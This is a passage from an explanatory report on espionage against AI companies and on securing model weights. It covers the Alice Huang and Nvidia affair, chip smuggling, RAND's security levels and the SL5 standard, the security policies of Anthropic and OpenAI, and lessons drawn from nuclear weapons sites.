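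If the reported dates are right, the government may have known of her contacts for up to a year and a half before Nvidia learned of them from a newspaper. By contrast, the FBI worked with GE Aviation to trap Xu Yanjun. An ordinary company depends on the government to share what government surveillance finds.

The disagreement about Alice Huang may also have lasted because officials rarely discussed it together. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, has lost many staff since Trump's term began. AsiaOne reported that the council held no cabinet-level meetings about her and Nvidia.

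### What a cleared person would have had to report

In 2019 the Energy Department gave Jensen Huang a Q clearance, which allows access to highly classified nuclear information, for work with Los Alamos, according to CNN's account as summarised by Harrison Dupré. Nvidia has worked with the government on supercomputers for years. CNN reported that he held the clearance until as recently as March 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it was revoked when Huang left Nvidia in November, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). By either account, he held it throughout the relationship.

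The 2016 reporting directive would have required him to report a close tie to a foreign national even if he did not suspect her of spying. If he had reported it in 2024, security officials could have questioned him or suspended his access well before her reported contacts with the Ministry of State Security began in the spring of 2025.

It is not publicly known whether Huang filed such a report. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, said after the closed interview that Huang knew essentially nothing about his clearance or the duty to report relationships with foreigners. The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026* likewise reported that he had told lawmakers he did not know the clearance's status or category. If he filed nothing, one of classification's main advantages over trade secrecy failed because the cleared person did not know about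 the reporting rule and the agency that had cleared him apparently did not notice.

The reporting duty exists to protect classified information, so it would have protected Nvidia's secrets only incidentally. An executive without a clearance does not have to make such a report to the government. A company can require staff to disclose relationships with customers, but may find that rule hard to enforce against its own chief executive.

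### Smuggled chips and the investigations

Many American officials consider the chips a more serious problem than the relationship, according to AsiaOne. Megaspeed bought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips. Some went to data centres in South-east Asia that served Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and investigators suspect that others were smuggled into China. The intelligence reportedly includes shipping records that show the roles of Alice Huang and Kang Wei in a network of companies. These records have not been made public, but shipping records are better evidence than an analyst's reading of a conversation. Megaspeed says that it complies with export law and that Huang left the company in August 2025.

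On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had followed the law, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about Huang's sales to China rather than his private life (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

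Smuggling chips breaks export law but, like the Soviet Union's purchases through dummy companies, does not involve stealing secrets. Smuggled chips could still be worth more to China than stolen documents such as those Ding took, which are of little use without the chips.

On 6 December CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Huang had broken the law on foreign agents. This investigation was separate from an existing one into chip exports. AsiaOne's *FBI investigating Alice Huang for foreign agent violations* (2026) identified the law as the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do certain kinds of work for foreign interests to disclose it. To prove a violation, prosecutors would need to show that she had hidden such work, but not that she had stolen anything.

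### Counting Chinese spies and FBI staff

Reports on these cases often include large estimates of the size of Chinese intelligence. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives a European intelligence agency's estimate of about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That total includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, so most of them may never work against a foreign company.

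The same article attributes to the FBI an estimate that China's government-backed hackers outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by at least 50 to one. This cannot be right, because more than a million Americans work in cybersecurity. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if those staff worked only on China. Wray was asking for a larger budget at the time, and he did not explain how the bureau had counted the hackers. His figure also did not cover the counterintelligence agents who would handle a case like Alice Huang's.

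## Security assessments of whether an AI company could withstand a state

A security assessment tries to judge in advance what would happen if a capable state made one AI company its top priority and spent years and large sums attacking it. The known cases do not show this, because they cover only what states did to organisations they chose to attack, and only where somebody noticed.

Assessors interview people who have protected important networks, and they write a threat model, which describes the attacker they have in mind and what that attacker can do. They may also hire a team to try to break in under agreed rules. A successful break-in proves that the company has a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that the company stopped one group with a limited budget, which may not know the methods that states keep secret.

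### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic and others now use an assessment by the American research organisation RAND (2024) as a benchmark. It covers only the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security. Fourteen of the 32 worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. More than half therefore had inside knowledge of these companies but were not entirely independent of them.

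RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each group. RAND then placed each protective measure in the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the ratings are RAND's estimates of where opinion centred, not true averages. RAND ignored claims that a group could not use a method if members of that group had already used it.

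| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary access controls and login checks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
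| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, which is more cautious wording than the "likely" used for SL1 to SL4. Stopping most operations may not be enough, because a state can try again. If a company's defences defeat 95 percent of operations and states make 20 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the weights would probably be stolen. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should resist, though not all against one company.

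The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The SL4 and SL5 recommendations are therefore informed opinions, and nobody has measured how well they work. Measuring this from public cases would be hard. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

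### What the highest level would take

RAND's requirements for SL5 include protection equivalent to what the government demands for Top Secret information in its most restricted intelligence programs. Companies would have to accept strict limits on their hardware and software suppliers, and leave an urgent fault unrepaired if fixing it meant connecting an outside device to an isolated network. They would also need new equipment, because a model that serves customers over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. Its only estimate of timing was that some of the work might take years.

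*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025 and includes security staff from AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that companies must order years ahead.

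The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main defence is to keep the weights in sealed-off parts of an already isolated network and physically limit how fast data can leave. Because the weights are large, this would make them slow to steal. Copying out a one-terabyte file would take about 12 days at one megabyte a second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second. The limit would work even if the attacker had defeated every other control on the network, but it would also make it hard to train one model across several sites.

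Thiergart and colleagues are less confident about staff. They propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring, which they call the strongest version of government clearance that private companies can manage. They leave open whether this would be enough, or whether companies would need the government's help or new legal powers.

### Where the leading developers stand

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. This was a personal estimate, based on close contact with the companies, which do not publish their levels.

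Anthropic's standards specify which attackers they cover. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter standard, known as ASL-3, under which the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. To decide whether it met the security part of the standard, Anthropic asked whether the model's weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. It narrowed the standard that same month. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The new version would not have covered Hall, Greenglass or Fuchs. Anthropic may still defend against such people, but it has not promised that its defences would stop them.

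Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the company's own plan at ASL-3 security or better. It recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that level on its own, because a careful company that paused to improve its safeguards could fall behind careless ones.

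This argument is partly right about theft. A state that wants a powerful model needs to steal from only one developer, so strong security at Anthropic would achieve less if a rival with an equally good model had weak security. But Anthropic's security would still remove one target, and the best model at any time may belong to only one company. Anthropic has also started research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests it does not think existing methods are good enough.

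An incident in 2026 tested Anthropic's controls against opponents much weaker than a state. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a login key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April. The company had again relied on someone else to notice the problem, but it then contained the incident within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights, so the defences around the most valuable files held.

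OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level in hacking. The company had already begun using isolated test environments, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These measures are sensible, but listing them does not show which attackers they would stop.

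Models like Astra also make the RAND levels harder to apply. The levels are based on what attackers could do in 2024. A criminal group with a model good at hacking may now be able to do what only a state could do then, so a company could fall a level even if its defenses stay the same. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and it is unclear which side will gain more.

Faisal reported that outside reviews rated both OpenAI and Anthropic as highly vulnerable to state hackers, which is consistent with Thiergart's estimate and the limited scope of ASL-3. A top-priority operation by a leading state therefore seems likely to succeed against either company. This judgment warrants moderate confidence because reviewers and companies keep most of the details secret.

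### How nuclear weapons sites test their security

Nuclear weapons sites have tested their defences for decades, and the government has published some of the results. In one kind of test, guards defend a site against a mock attack, using weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two guards at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores highly enriched uranium, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a June 2003 exercise, which made the result unreliable. Guards also described other kinds of cheating going back to the 1980s.

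In July 2012 three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds the uranium. The inspector general found that guards had responded badly to alarms and that the site had not maintained important security equipment. The protesters were far less capable than the attackers in the exercises, so a site that trains against skilled attackers can still fail at basic security.

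Mock attacks mainly test how well a site protects its materials, while keeping secrets safe depends more on the people who know them. The department's Human Reliability Program requires yearly reviews by supervisors, medical and psychological evaluations, and random drug tests. It covers people in particularly sensitive jobs, such as handling weapons or their nuclear materials, but not everyone who knows a secret.

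Finding a spy among thousands of honest employees is difficult even with a fairly accurate test. After the Wen Ho Lee case, the Energy Department asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the polygraph, or lie detector. The Academy's 2003 report gave an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence supported.

| How strict the test is | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest employees who fail |
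|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

Only one in 200 of the people who fail the strict test is a spy, and most spies pass the lenient one. An AI company that screened its staff would face the same trade-off between flagging innocent people and missing spies, whatever test it used.

Inspections can also find problems that then go unfixed for years. In 1999 a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the Energy Department had taken 45 months to repair a broken doorknob that gave access to classified areas. The panel concluded that the department could not reform itself, and Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration later that year.

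RAND's security levels for AI companies include similar tests. At SL3, an elite outside team that has seen the system's design and code tries to get past its defences. At SL4, the tests also include attempts to take the weights out. The main difference is who checks the results. Government inspectors can report on a weapons site against the wishes of the contractor that runs it. Anthropic plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year, but that reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. Published failures at weapons sites come partly from a stronger system for finding failures, so they are poor evidence that AI companies are safer.

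### How far the bomb case carries over

An AI company has knowledge that could save a rival state years of work, as the Manhattan Project did. But to use the stolen knowledge, the thief would need different additional resources in each case.

| Stolen item | What the thief still needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and the factories to make it | Decades |
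| Centrifuge design | Uranium, precision parts and a plant | Decades |
| Model weights | Computers to run the model, and its architecture (the structure of the network) | Until better models are available |
| AI training methods | Chips, data and skilled engineers | Until others find the same method or a better one |

A thief can start using stolen weights almost at once, whereas a stolen bomb design was useless without fissile material. RAND thinks the weights might also reveal the architecture. It cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train but that a similar model produces a thousand tokens for less than half a cent, so the training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Thiergart points out that the thief could also remove the safety training. A state would still need large numbers of advanced chips to run many thousands of copies, so export controls could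 limit the value of stolen weights.

Model weights also lose their value faster than the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which would have produced an equally destructive weapon two years later. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer that kept up with the methods could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

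Stealing a model's weights does not teach a thief how to build the next model. The training methods matter more for that, because a developer can use a good one in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more valuable than any single model, although a thief without chips, data and engineers could do little with them. In this respect, the methods are more like a bomb design than the weights are.

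Methods are also much harder to guard. They are in code, documents and employees' heads, and an engineer may be able to explain an important one in a short conversation. Historians estimate that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages on the bomb. Sending those pages as plain text through the ten-kilobyte connection would take about an hour, while a terabyte of weights would take years. Limiting the flow of data therefore protects weights well but does little to protect methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation instead, with stricter divisions at each level. Their evidence is more limited than RAND's on weights, since it comes mainly from 20 experts.

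The difference between weights and methods may not last. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for companies close to automating AI research. If a stolen model could do that research, it could help the thief build its successor, and even a year's use of it might be very valuable. Losing the weights would then be more dangerous than losing a bomb design was, because the thief would gain some of the expertise as well as the product.

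Some critics object to copying nuclear secrecy, even if they accept that theft is a serious danger. In his 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein warned scientists in other fields that such controls are hard to remove and may not stop a technology from spreading. He thought secrecy might make sense for information that could do much more harm than good, that others were unlikely to discover independently, and that someone could control. Model weights meet the last two conditions fairly well, since nobody will arrive at the same file by accident. Many training methods do not, because rival companies work on the same problems and often find similar answers.

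Thiergart wants much stronger security but doubts that government methods would suit AI companies. American clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not US citizens, and strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much. Thiergart also thinks it would be extremely hard to get the best engineers to move to data centres in the desert.

The Manhattan Project got its scientists to move to the desert, but it also accepted a higher risk of espionage to work faster, and it could point to the war as justification. When an AI company makes the same choice for commercial reasons, other people bear much of the risk.
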